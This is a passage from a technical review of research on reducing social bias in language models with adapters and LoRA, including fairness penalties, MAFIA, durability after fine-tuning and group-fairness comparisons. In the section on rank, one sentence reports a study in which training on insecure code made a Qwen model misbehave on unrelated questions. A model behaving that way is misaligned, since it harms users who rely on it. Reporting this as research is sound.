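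| Training | Bias after occupation prompts | Bias in generated text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.447 | 0.531 | 117.8 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.492 | 118.6 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.459 | 118.7 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.000 | 0.218 | 121.0 |
| Swapped text | 0.703 | 0.208 | 118.0 |
| Swapped text and penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.205 | 118.0 |

With λ at 0.01, bias after occupation prompts fell by 92%, but bias in generated text fell by only 7%. The occupation test uses almost the same formula as the fairness term, so training directly lowers the bias it measures. Generated text became about as balanced as with swapped data only when λ was close to 1.

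The term also ignores context. It pushes the probabilities of "he" and "she" together even after "My sister said that", where "she" should be more likely. Qian and colleagues left a context-aware version to future work. Swapping gendered words in the text avoids the problem, because "My sister said that she was tired" becomes "My brother said that he was tired", and the pronoun still matches the noun. Both methods need a list of word pairs, and neither can handle a word like "pregnant", which has no counterpart.

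### ADELE

Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, combined swapped text with adapters in a method called ADELE. They froze the weights of BERT and inserted a small adapter into each of its layers. The adapter takes the vector h that the layer has computed and changes it to

h + f(h × W_down) × W_up

W_down compresses the vector to a few numbers, f is a simple non-linear function, and W_up expands the result back to the vector's original size. In a later experiment of this kind, the adapters compressed BERT's 768-number vectors to 16 numbers and had 304,320 trainable parameters in total, less than 0.3% of the model.

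Next they swapped the gendered words in a corpus and trained the adapters on the original and swapped sentences together. The loss was BERT's ordinary one:

L = −Σ log π(hidden word | the other words)

Fairness enters only through the data, with no fairness term or λ in the loss. If "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" occur equally often, the model gets the lowest loss on "___ is a doctor" by giving each pronoun a probability of 50%. The main loss therefore favours equal treatment instead of competing with it. However, the developer has no weight to increase if the effect is too small, and bias that doesn't show in the listed words stays in the data.

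Developers can remove the adapter at any time and get the original BERT back. Lauscher and colleagues also transferred the method to six other languages using a multilingual version of BERT, and the software toolkit *FairLangProc* (2025) still includes it. The effect was modest, though. When Jain, Sathe and colleagues later tested ADELE in *MAFIA* (2024), it moved BERT's gender score from 60.3% to 59.6% on StereoSet and from 57.3% to 53.8% on CrowS-Pairs. The ideal score on both is 50%.

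### Adapters compared with other ways of tuning

An adapter with so few parameters might remove less bias than fine-tuning the whole model. Xie and Lukasiewicz tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) by training BERT and GPT-2 on the same swapped Wikipedia text in four ways. Besides full fine-tuning and adapters, they tried prompt tuning, which trains a few extra vectors placed in front of the input, and prefix tuning, which adds such vectors to the attention step of every layer. The gender results below are averages over five runs.

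| Method | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | BERT, StereoSet | BERT, perplexity | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, StereoSet | GPT-2, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.3% | 60.3% | 5.2 | 56.9% | 62.7% | 29.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.1% | 56.4% | 5.5 | 55.9% | 61.9% | 81.8 |
| Prefix tuning | 53.6% | 57.8% | 4.4 | 54.7% | 61.4% | 31.4 |
| Prompt tuning | 57.6% | 58.1% | 4.6 | 54.1% | 61.3% | 30.6 |
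| Adapter | 51.7% | 56.0% | 4.9 | 52.3% | 60.3% | 35.3 |

(BERT's perplexity uses a different formula, so it isn't comparable with GPT-2's.)

Despite their small size, adapters came closest to 50% on both tests and in both models. The absolute changes were small, however. CrowS-Pairs has 262 examples about gender, so BERT's improvement from 57.3% to 51.7% is a net change in about 15 of them. GPT-2's StereoSet score was still above 60%.

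Full fine-tuning nearly tripled GPT-2's perplexity, but much of the increase came from the choice of training text. The examples were single sentences from Wikipedia, whereas GPT-2 was originally trained on long web pages. When Xie and Lukasiewicz instead used web text in passages of 1,024 tokens, perplexity after full fine-tuning was 38.

The longer passages also made the adapters less effective. In single runs, GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score with an adapter was 51.2% after training on separate Wikipedia sentences, 59.9% after training on long Wikipedia passages and 56.9% after training on web text. The model had also scored 56.9% before debiasing. Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect that long passages dilute the signal from the swapped words, because GPT-2's loss averages over all tokens. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, since a longer passage usually contains more swapped words too. Context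 may also matter, because once a passage has mentioned "Mrs Jones", the model can predict "she" without learning anything about doctors.

Race and religion proved harder, even with adapters 12 to 24 times larger. BERT's religion score on CrowS-Pairs rose from 62.9% to 68.0% with an adapter and to 83.1% with prompt tuning, further from the ideal of 50%. Xie and Lukasiewicz blame the word lists. Their list for race had only six sets of words, such as "black, white, asian", and "black" often refers only to the colour.

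### MAFIA

Jain and colleagues first expanded the word lists. They collected terms from Wikidata, a public database, and used an OpenAI model to propose a counterpart for each. This gave them 156 pairs for race and 86 for religion, compared with 7 and 6 in earlier work. They then trained separate BERT adapters for gender, race, religion and profession. The race adapter lowered BERT's StereoSet score for race from 57.0% to 51.9%, and the religion adapter lowered its score for religion from 59.7% to 55.3%.

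However, these adapters made the model worse. With the gender adapter, BERT gave a meaningful completion a higher probability than a meaningless one in 70% of StereoSet examples, down from 84%. Jain and colleagues also tested the model on rating how similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5. They kept the debiasing adapter frozen and trained a second adapter for the task. The gender adapter reduced the average gap between gender groups from 0.18 to 0.09, but the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.78 to 0.66. With any of the other three adapters, the correlation fell to about 0.45.

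In one example from Jain and colleagues, BERT gave a similarity score of 1.25 to two unrelated sentences, "A man is flying a plane" and "A train has crashed into a valley", and 1.79 when "woman" replaced "man". The model with the gender adapter gave 3.16 and 3.19, which is more equal but much less accurate. Jain and colleagues found that the debiased models gave similar scores to almost any pair of sentences, and a model that does this will look fair in any comparison between groups.

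MAFIA keeps all four adapters in the model and adds a fusion layer, which learns from the task how much weight to give each adapter's output. The correlation rose to 0.84, above the original BERT's, and the gender gap was 0.12. The gaps for race and religion also fell by about a third. The fused model had a larger gender gap than the single gender adapter but was far more accurate.

*Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) had already described combining adapters, with a separate one for each protected attribute that users can insert or remove on demand. According to Jain and colleagues, that earlier method trained the fusion layer on both a fairness objective and the task, while MAFIA uses the task loss alone. MAFIA's fusion layer gives the model more trainable parameters than the BERT it was compared with, which could explain some of the gain in accuracy.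 Fusing four adapters trained on unswapped text would have been a useful control. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the fusion layer is specific to one task, so developers have to train a new one for each task.

### Does the fairness survive another round of training?

MAFIA froze its debiasing adapters during task training, but Jain and colleagues report that ADELE fine-tuned the whole model for each new task. A model fine-tuned this way may relearn stereotypes if the task's data contains them.

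Xie and Lukasiewicz raised this worry and tested models on WinoBias, where a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The test measures bias as the gap between the model's F1 scores on sentences that fit a gender stereotype and sentences that go against one. After training on this task, BERT scored 66.3 on the harder sentences with an adapter and 69.5 with full fine-tuning, and the bias gap was 0.5 points with the adapter and 2.9 with full fine-tuning. GPT-2 scored 60.3 with an adapter and 63.4 with full fine-tuning, and both gaps were below one point. These results come from single runs. They show that an adapter can learn the task with little bias, but not whether earlier debiasing lasts, because the training started from the original models instead of the debiased ones.

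Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did test this, using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They fine-tuned it on one dataset with a method to reduce bias, replaced its output layer, and then fine-tuned the whole model on another dataset with no such method. One of their methods was a fairness penalty for classifiers of hate speech:

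main loss + α × Σ φ(w, x)²

Here φ(w, x) is the change in the model's prediction when an identity word w, such as "Muslim", is removed from the text x, and α is a fixed weight. The other method trained the model so that a second classifier couldn't recover the sensitive attribute from the model's internal representations.

The hate speech data consisted of posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table gives the differences in false-positive rates between identity words on a large set of template sentences, so lower values are fairer.

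| Earlier data → final data | No earlier training | Earlier training without the penalty | Earlier training with the penalty | Penalty in the final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → other posts from Gab | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Jin and colleagues concluded that the reduction in bias carries over to later fine-tuning. The evidence is good when both datasets come from the same source, where the penalty lowered the bias figure from 17.7 to 10.0. When the sources differed, most of the improvement came from the earlier training itself, and the penalty contributed only one or two points of it, which is within the variation between runs. Applying the penalty during the final training worked much better in every case.

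Their other results were mixed too. In a test on tweets in African American English, the share that the model correctly treated as harmless rose from 78.8% to 81.2%, a better result than reducing bias during the final training. In a pronoun task, the gap on WinoBias was 8.0 points with no earlier training, 10.5 with ordinary earlier training and 9.3 with bias reduction, so bias reduction undid only part of the harm from the earlier training.

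Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, reached the opposite conclusion. They applied three methods to seven BERT-type models: training on swapped text, training with extra dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), and a loss that removes gender information from the model's internal vectors. All three lowered scores on tests like StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. After fine-tuning, however, the debiased models generally showed more gender bias than the originals when predicting occupations from biographies and when judging whether one sentence follows from another, but less when rating sentence similarity.

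They also measured the bias of two models and their debiased versions every 500 steps, up to step 5,500. Bias rose during fine-tuning in all of them, which Kaneko and colleagues describe as the models relearning their biases. Part of the rise would happen even without relearning, because each model starts the task with an untrained output layer, and a classifier that can't yet recognise nurses or surgeons has true-positive rates too low to differ much between men and women. Comparing the debiased and original models at the same step is more informative, and the debiased version was sometimes the more biased one, even early in fine-tuning.

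In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) found that the answer depended on the test. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on two sets of online comments, Jigsaw and RtGender, and measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and SEAT. SEAT measures how closely a model's internal vectors associate male and female names with ideas such as career and family, with 0 meaning no association. The BERT results below include one of their six SEAT tests.

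| BERT | CrowS-Pairs: before, after Jigsaw, after RtGender | SEAT: before, after Jigsaw, after RtGender |
|---|---|---|
| Not debiased | 57.3%, 51.9%, 56.1% | 0.93, 0.56, −0.27 |
| Swapped text | 55.3%, 42.4%, 47.7% | 0.79, 0.60, 1.96 |
| Extra dropout | 55.7%, 48.1%, 42.0% | 0.89, 0.52, 0.91 |

The ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50%, and 42.4% is about as far from it as the original 57.3%. Jeoung and Diesner instead treat a lower score as less biased and conclude that fine-tuning strengthened the debiasing. The undebiased model's score also fell. After fine-tuning on RtGender, the model trained on swapped text showed by far the strongest stereotype on SEAT.

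They also used causal mediation analysis, which changes part of a model's input and traces how the effect passes through its components. They replaced "engineer" with "woman" in "The engineer said that" and measured the relative change in the odds of "she" against "he". For professions stereotyped as female, they used "man" instead. Averaged over many professions, the change was 2.87 in the original model, 2.05 after training on swapped text and 0.12 after fine-tuning on Jigsaw. Most of the effect passed through the first two layers.

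Jeoung and Diesner take the drop to 0.12 as a sign that fine-tuning itself reduced bias. But even an unbiased model should make "she" much more likely after "The woman said that", so a change close to zero suggests that the model had lost much of its ability to match pronouns to nouns. The fine-tuning trained it only to classify comments, and nothing in the loss function preserved its word predictions. Such damage could also push CrowS-Pairs scores towards 50%.

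### Why the studies disagree

The data for the new task is one likely reason. Kaneko and colleagues note that masculine words outnumbered feminine ones in all three of their datasets, and that a dataset's labels can carry a stereotype even when its sentences don't. The number of models that became more biased rose with the skew of the dataset, but the more skewed datasets were also larger. The biographies and the similarity data were almost equally skewed, at 1.7 and 1.6 masculine words for each feminine one, but there were 44 times as many biographies. The amount of further training may therefore matter as much as the skew.

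Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, fine-tuned a debiased BERT on between 100 and 10,000 examples and varied the share of sentences with female words. Models fine-tuned on smaller datasets were less biased. In most cases the fine-tuned model was more biased than the debiased model it started from, so they call the debiased model's score an approximate lower bound on bias after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues mostly moved between similar tasks, so their models may have had less to unlearn.

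The choice of measure also matters. Liu and colleagues' debiased BERT scored 53.2% on StereoSet, and fine-tuning on three tasks raised this to between 54.5% and 54.9%. The original BERT scores about 60%, so most of the improvement survived on this measure. They also measured bias in the tasks themselves, for both BERT and RoBERTa. In all six comparisons, the models debiased beforehand were 5% to 40% less biased but 3 to 9 points worse at the task. Kaneko and colleagues found only weak agreement between the two kinds of measure. Across their 28 original and debiased models, one of nine correlations was significant after fine-tuning.

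The debiasing methods also changed different things. Jin and colleagues used a penalty to make a hate-speech classifier rely less on identity words, then tested other hate-speech classifiers for the same fault. They found that the penalty also made the model's reliance on those words less likely to change early in later training. Kaneko and colleagues changed general associations between words and gender, which may have little to do with how a new output layer sorts biographies. They describe the earlier study as covering only two datasets, both about gender, but it used six datasets and three kinds of bias. They fairly criticize it for testing only one model.

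Jin and colleagues tried to protect the debiased weights by freezing everything except the output layer. Bias fell in one of three transfers and rose in the other two, and the models became less accurate in all three. Liu and colleagues had more success with a penalty that holds selected parts of the model near their debiased values. For BERT's occupation predictions, the penalty cut the gap between men and women from 0.013 to 0.003, while accuracy fell from 66.8% to 66.1%.

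All of these durability studies debiased models by changing the models' own weights, not by training an adapter, so they provide little evidence about whether the effect of a frozen debiasing adapter would last. They also used models with well under a billion parameters, and their results may not hold for current instruction-tuned models.

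## Whether LoRA changes fairness when no fairness term is used

To measure the effect of a fairness term in LoRA training, a developer needs to know what LoRA would have done without it. Suppose the gap in approval rates between two groups is 10 percentage points in the original model and 6 points after LoRA training with a fairness term. If LoRA training on the same data without the term also brings the gap down to 6 points, the term had no effect on the gap. If training without the term widens the gap to 15 points, the term reduced it by 9 points, rather than the 4 suggested by a comparison with the original model. Most research on LoRA and fairness has studied training without a fairness term, according to *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025).

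### Why a small adapter could matter

Ding and colleagues worried that LoRA might reduce accuracy more for minority groups because it limits what a model can fit. Earlier studies had found that two other techniques with this limitation can have that effect, even when overall accuracy stays good. Pruning deletes some of a model's weights, and differentially private training adds noise to the gradients so that the model can't memorise individual records. A small group contributes little to the average loss, so when a model's capacity is limited, fitting the majority's patterns reduces the loss most.

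LoRA could also leave the original model's bias in place. Training usually starts with the matrix B at zero, which makes the product BA zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the original. A low-rank update may not change the model enough to remove its bias. This limit would help when the bias is in the new data, because the model would absorb less of it.

### Ordinary tasks

Ding and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two language models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and two image models, ViT-Base and the stronger Swin-v2-Large. They trained the language models to detect hate speech in short comments about gender (13,976 comments), race (11,670), religion (6,081) and sexuality (7,297). They trained the image models to classify faces by gender and age, and compared results by race. They used five random seeds and held out a different fifth of the data each time. LoRA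 matched full fine-tuning in overall performance on every task, though some tasks needed a higher rank. Matching performance matters because a model that has learned less may appear more or less fair for that reason alone.

"On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models" reports no consistent pattern of LoRA making models less fair than full fine-tuning. The comparison covered worst-group accuracy, the gap between the best and worst groups, demographic parity and equalized odds. Where the two methods differed on hate speech, the fairer one sometimes depended on whether the model was Llama 2 or Mistral. On ViT-Base, LoRA looked worse, with lower accuracy for Black faces in age classification and a larger violation of equalized odds for Asian faces in gender classification. Both differences disappeared on Swin-v2-Large. Group size didn't explain much either, since accuracy on the hate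 speech data neither rose nor fell steadily as groups got larger.

The study is better at ruling out large harms than small ones. A fifth of the religion data is about 1,200 comments, spread over several religions. In a group with 100 test comments and 80% accuracy, the standard error in a single run is 4 percentage points. Ding and colleagues also note that they didn't test combinations of groups, such as Asian atheists.

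The paper also measured calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, for example. A model that is overconfident about one group could mislead people who rely on its scores. Calibration was similar for both methods, even in the worst-calibrated groups, but more of LoRA's predictions were below 10% or above 90%.

The privacy evaluation used membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a particular example was in the training data. Minority examples may be easier to identify because models tend to memorise unusual cases. Overall, LoRA was about as resistant as full fine-tuning, and group size had no clear effect. The main attack compares the target with "shadow" models that the attacker trains. Here all the shadow models used LoRA, so they may have resembled the LoRA targets more closely, which would make LoRA look slightly worse than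 it is. Full fine-tuning was indeed slightly more resistant to this attack on both language models. Against a simpler attack without shadow models, LoRA was slightly more resistant on Llama 2, and there was no real difference on Mistral.

The translation task tested the effect of biased training data. Turkish pronouns don't mark gender, so a model translating into English has to choose between "he" and "she" in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". After training on balanced translations, both models used stereotyped and counter-stereotyped pronouns about equally often with either training method. After training on stereotyped translations, both became heavily biased, though Llama 2 was less biased when trained with LoRA. This fits the idea that LoRA learns less from the training data, but Mistral showed no such difference.

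### Models that prefer an answer token

Ding and colleagues also trained the language models to predict the text of 50,000 Yelp reviews. They chose reviews that gave little clue to the writer's gender, then prompted the models to predict it. An unbiased model should predict "male" and "female" equally often.

The models' answers depended heavily on the answer tokens. In one test, the researchers asked whether a review's author identified as gender-neutral and offered "1) Yes, 2) No". The fully fine-tuned chat version of Llama 2 answered yes for 100% of the reviews, and the version with a rank-8 LoRA adapter did so for 2%. When the researchers swapped the options to "1) No, 2) Yes", the figures became 0% and 98%. Neither result reveals anything about gender, because the fully fine-tuned model chose option 1 every time and the LoRA model nearly always chose option 2.

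Asking about men and women separately and subtracting the results may not cancel such a preference. The table shows how often Llama 2 answered yes when asked whether a man had written the review, and how often when asked whether a woman had.

| Llama 2 version | Training | Yes to "male" | Yes to "female" | Apparent lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | None | 77% | 31% | Male, 46 points |
| Chat | Full fine-tuning | 36% | 30% | Male, 6 points |
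| Chat | LoRA, rank 256 | 25% | 39% | Female, 14 points |
| Chat | LoRA, rank 8 | 74% | 57% | Male, 16 points |
| Base | None | 90% | 48% | Male, 42 points |
| Base | Full fine-tuning | 100% | 99% | Male, 1 point |
| Base | LoRA, rank 256 | 97% | 98% | Female, 1 point |
| Base | LoRA, rank 8 | 24% | 74% | Female, 50 points |

Results from the base version alone would suggest that a rank-8 adapter makes the model attribute the reviews to women, but results from the chat version suggest the opposite. The fully fine-tuned base version answers yes to almost everything, so its answers could hardly differ by gender, and the small difference it shows is weak evidence about gender bias.

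Reordering the options, reversing the question and replacing the letters with rare symbols all failed to remove the problem. Ding and colleagues therefore relied on a test that avoids "yes", "no" and option letters. It compares the probabilities of "male" and "female" as the next word after a review and a phrase such as "says a". A model might still prefer one of these words for reasons unrelated to the review. On this test, fine-tuning tended to reduce bias, and LoRA was no more biased than full fine-tuning.

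The same problem can affect any fairness test that reads a single answer token, including BBQ and DiscrimEval. Comparing two groups on the same question helps only if the model's preference for particular answer tokens is mild.

### Data meant to reduce bias

Ding and colleagues avoided tasks that teach a model to be fair because they wanted to isolate the side effects of the training method. Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) used such a task in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* and found that low-rank adapters learned it poorly.

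Das and colleagues had Llama 2 7B and the older OPT 1.3B complete prompts about gender and sexual orientation, such as "she should work as a". Another language model, Tulu, picked out the toxic or stereotyped completions and wrote five harmless alternatives to each. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on these alternatives, either in full or with adapters of rank 2 to 64, and counted how many completions Tulu still judged harmful. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions, but adapters of the lowest ranks left most of them. A version of the test about race gave similar results for OPT.

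They also measured the KL divergence between the tuned models' next-token probabilities and those of the original Llama 2. The divergence rose with LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning produced a much larger divergence than any adapter did. With a rank of 2, OPT's predictions for "she should work as a" were nearly the same as before training at every layer they inspected.

Das and colleagues attribute this to low rank, but too little training is another possible cause. They ran the experiment once, for a single pass through the data, and updated the weights only once per 256 examples. They report one learning rate for this task, 5 × 10⁻⁵, although developers usually give LoRA a higher rate than full fine-tuning. A model with a LoRA adapter starts out identical to the original model, so a few small updates will leave it close to the original whatever the adapter's rank. Training every adapter until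 it reached the same loss as the fully fine-tuned model would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Other work shows that LoRA can learn a shift of this kind. In *PRIDE* (2025), training on the QueerNews corpus using LoRA with default ranks significantly reduced language models' bias against LGBTQ+ identities. The effect was large (Cohen's d = −1.76), though the reported statistics imply that it was calculated from only about eight pairs of scores. For Gemma 7B, the training over-corrected the bias. Training a ten-token soft prompt instead had no significant effect.

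A model trained with LoRA can also learn a new bias. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) simulated annotators who favoured answers signed with names that signalled a particular gender and race. Ordinary DPO training on their choices raised the probability of the favoured kind of name from about 50% to 96%. Models learned the bias in every setting tested, including full fine-tuning of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model.

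### Whether the two studies contradict each other

The two studies mostly address different questions. Ding and colleagues tested whether models trained with LoRA treat groups differently when they perform an ordinary task as well as fully fine-tuned models. Das and colleagues tested whether LoRA learns a debiasing dataset as well as full fine-tuning does under the same training schedule. LoRA could do no harm to fairness on an ordinary task and still learn too little from a debiasing dataset.

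The studies do overlap on classification. Das and colleagues report that low ranks widen the accuracy gap between the majority and minority classes. They trained models to label film reviews (IMDb) and sentences (SST2) as positive or negative, after removing some of the examples of one class. The table gives the gap in percentage points. Its column headings follow the most likely reading of the paper's labels. It omits OPT's IMDb results because they are identical in both settings, which is probably a copying error.

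| Training | GPT-2, IMDb, half removed | GPT-2, IMDb, quarter removed | GPT-2, SST2, half removed | GPT-2, SST2, quarter removed | OPT, SST2, half removed | OPT, SST2, quarter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 14.5 | 7.8 | 17.4 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 13.4 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 10.3 | 3.4 | 14.2 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 11.2 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 3.4 |

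The "groups" here are positive and negative reviews, not groups of people. A classifier trained on data with few positive reviews learns to predict "negative" too often, and the gap measures that tendency. The result may not carry over to demographic groups, because the classifier isn't predicting a person's race or religion.

The pattern itself is mixed. GPT-2 had a clearly larger gap at rank 2 than after full fine-tuning, but for OPT, a larger model, all the differences were below one point. This resembles what Ding and colleagues saw when they replaced ViT-Base with a stronger model. GPT-2's larger gap on SST2 also doesn't reflect harm to the minority class. With a quarter of the minority examples removed, accuracy on that class was the same at rank 64 as after full fine-tuning, to the nearest tenth of a point, so the difference between gaps of 7.5 and 2.1 points must come from the majority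 class.

Ding and colleagues provide stronger evidence about demographic groups because they used actual demographic categories, larger language models and five seeds. The debiasing result from Das and colleagues is still a reasonable warning that an adapter may need a higher rank, a higher learning rate or more training before a developer can judge whether debiasing data works.

### Four methods after harmless fine-tuning

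*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) measured how far harmless fine-tuning moves a modern chat model's score on a standard fairness benchmark, which neither earlier study shows. It tested LoRA and three alternatives: prompt tuning; P-tuning, a variant that generates the extra prompt vectors with a small network; and IA³, which multiplies some of the model's internal values by learned numbers.

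The researchers tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on general conversations, using next-token training or DPO, and ran each configuration three times. They discarded models that broke down or became very poor at conversation, then tested the remaining 235 on a shortened BBQ with 15,876 questions. Most of the 19 models discarded for poor conversation were prompt-tuned Llama models, so the results may understate prompt tuning's harm.

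Accuracy fell overall, especially on ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is "unknown". The table gives the effect size for the change in accuracy on ambiguous questions relative to the original models, with a dash where the change was not statistically significant.

| BBQ category | LoRA | IA³ | Prompt tuning | P-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.62 | – | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Age | 0.64 | – | 0.56 | 0.83 |
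| Disability | 0.48 | – | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Gender identity | 0.59 | – | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Nationality | 0.57 | – | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Physical appearance | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.50 | – | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Religion | 0.78 | – | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.69 | – | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

These effect sizes measure how consistently accuracy moved in one direction, not how far it moved. Average changes are available for one setting, five passes of next-token training at a low learning rate. Ambiguous accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points with LoRA, 9.4 with prompt tuning and 21.6 with P-tuning. With IA³, ambiguous accuracy and the other three fairness measures were unchanged to three decimal places. IA³ may therefore have preserved fairness in that setting mainly because it barely changed the model.

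On disambiguated questions, LoRA had no significant overall effect on accuracy. Prompt tuning (0.82) and P-tuning (0.58) both did.

None of the four methods significantly changed either overall BBQ bias score. In the setting above, LoRA raised the ambiguous score by only 0.007. Together with the 5.9-point fall in accuracy, this implies about 3.3 more stereotyped answers and 2.6 more counter-stereotyped ones per 100 questions. The models mostly just named someone without evidence more often, much as in the spillover experiment on BBQ's gender questions, and the added answers favored the stereotyped person only slightly.

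Taraghi and colleagues recommend LoRA and IA³ over the two prompt-based methods. Their fairness results support IA³ more strongly than LoRA, which was not significantly better than either prompt-based method on any of the four overall measures. Race was one exception, because when the context supplied the answer, both prompt-based methods increased racial bias and LoRA did not.

Results also varied by model. Qwen showed no significant overall change on any measure, while ambiguous accuracy fell by at least 30 points in the worst quarter of Llama's results. DPO did less damage than next-token training (effect size 0.81 for ambiguous accuracy). A further 96 models tuned on programming tasks also lost ambiguous accuracy (effect size 0.67), so the problem isn't confined to conversational data.

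The study doesn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so it can't show which is better. It does show that training an adapter on harmless data can lower a model's BBQ score by several points. A fairness term could therefore be useful even if it only kept the score from falling.

### Rank

Ding and colleagues varied the rank on the language models up to 4,096, which is no restriction for a 4096 × 4096 matrix. Fairness in hate speech detection hardly depended on the rank. In translation, fairness stayed flat once the rank was high enough to produce good translations.

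Taraghi and colleagues compared ranks of 4, 8 and 16 in a smaller experiment. Ambiguous accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points at all three, but disambiguated accuracy rose by 0.2 points at rank 4 and fell by 7.3 at rank 8 and 8.1 at rank 16. They found no significant difference between any two ranks. However, they compared only four models, and with four pairs their test can't give a p-value below 0.125, however large the difference. The experiment therefore can't establish whether a higher rank does more damage.

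The effect of rank is also hard to separate from how much a model has learned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model misbehave on unrelated questions. The misbehaviour became less common as the rank rose, but every rank-64 adapter had reached a lower training loss than every rank-1 adapter. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, misbehaviour was rare at every rank. The experiment used a single seed and did not concern fairness, but it suggests that a finding about rank in 7-billion-parameter models may not hold for larger ones.

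## Adapter-trained classifiers with a fairness term

A developer can add a fairness term to the main loss and train one LoRA adapter on both. Several experiments of this kind use image classifiers, which output a simple label, so gaps between groups are easy to measure.

### Penalising unequal losses

Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, penalised differences between groups in the main loss itself:

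L + λ × Σ (L_g − L̄)²

L is the main loss over all examples, L_g is its average for group g, and L̄ is the average of the L_g. If two equally large groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, L̄ is 0.4 and the sum is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The term pushes the higher loss down and the lower one up equally hard. In this example, when λ is above 1.25, the upward push on the lower loss is stronger than the main loss's downward push, so training would make the model worse for the group it serves well. Sukumaran and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.01 to 100 and report that no model ended up equally bad for everyone.

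The fairness term needs a group label for every training example. In these experiments the groups appear to be the classes the model had to recognise, such as "landbird" and "waterbird", so the task labels also served as group labels. Attributes such as the world region where a photo was taken were used only for testing. The main results therefore concern whether a model recognises some kinds of object much worse than others.

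The table compares LoRA results with and without the penalty, averaged over three seeds. The gap is the difference, in points, between the F1 scores of the best and worst classes.

| Data | Model | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, with penalty | Gap, LoRA | Gap, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE (40 kinds of object) | CLIP | 97.4% | 97.6% | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| | DINO | 94.4% | 94.5% | 12.9 | 12.0 |
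| | ViT | 94.3% | 94.7% | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Waterbirds (2 kinds of bird) | CLIP | 93.8% | 93.9% | 19.3 | 18.6 |
| | DINO | 89.3% | 89.2% | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| | ViT | 91.8% | 90.9% | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| Aircrafts (100 kinds of aircraft) | CLIP | 82.0% | 86.7% | 80.9 | 71.1 |
| | DINO | 69.4% | 68.3% | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| | ViT | 70.1% | 70.5% | 72.0 | 72.4 |

The penalty helped CLIP on all three datasets, although the large improvement on Aircrafts varied widely between seeds. It made little difference for the other two models. One reason may be that Sukumaran and colleagues generally selected models by accuracy, which favours penalty weights too small to have much effect.

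On Waterbirds, the largest difference in true-positive rates between photos with land and water backgrounds fell from 43.9 to 37.8 points for CLIP and barely changed for DINO, from 31.6 to 31.8. Full fine-tuning of DINO without the penalty gave 52.9 points, so using LoRA mattered far more than the fairness term. The LoRA rank had no consistent effect.

### When nobody holds both kinds of label

A bank may know which customers repaid their loans but be barred from using data on their ethnicity. One version of *FairNet* (2025), a LoRA method for image and text classifiers, guesses missing group labels like these by looking for outliers in the model's internal vectors.

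*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, by Kamalaruban and colleagues at the company Featurespace, instead divides the work between two parties. A developer has images with task labels, such as "smiling", and a compliance officer has similar images with gender labels. They start from the same frozen model and exchange adapters, but never images, labels or the output layers that turn the model's internal vectors into predictions.

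W denotes the frozen weights, T the developer's task adapter, and S an adapter trained to predict gender. Ordinary LoRA training minimises the task loss of W + T. Kamalaruban and colleagues compared it with three alternatives.

**Subtraction.** The officer trains S, and the developer subtracts it before training T:

minimise task loss of (W − λS + T)

The idea comes from work on making language models less toxic. Since S is a product of two matrices, subtracting it means changing the sign of only one of them.

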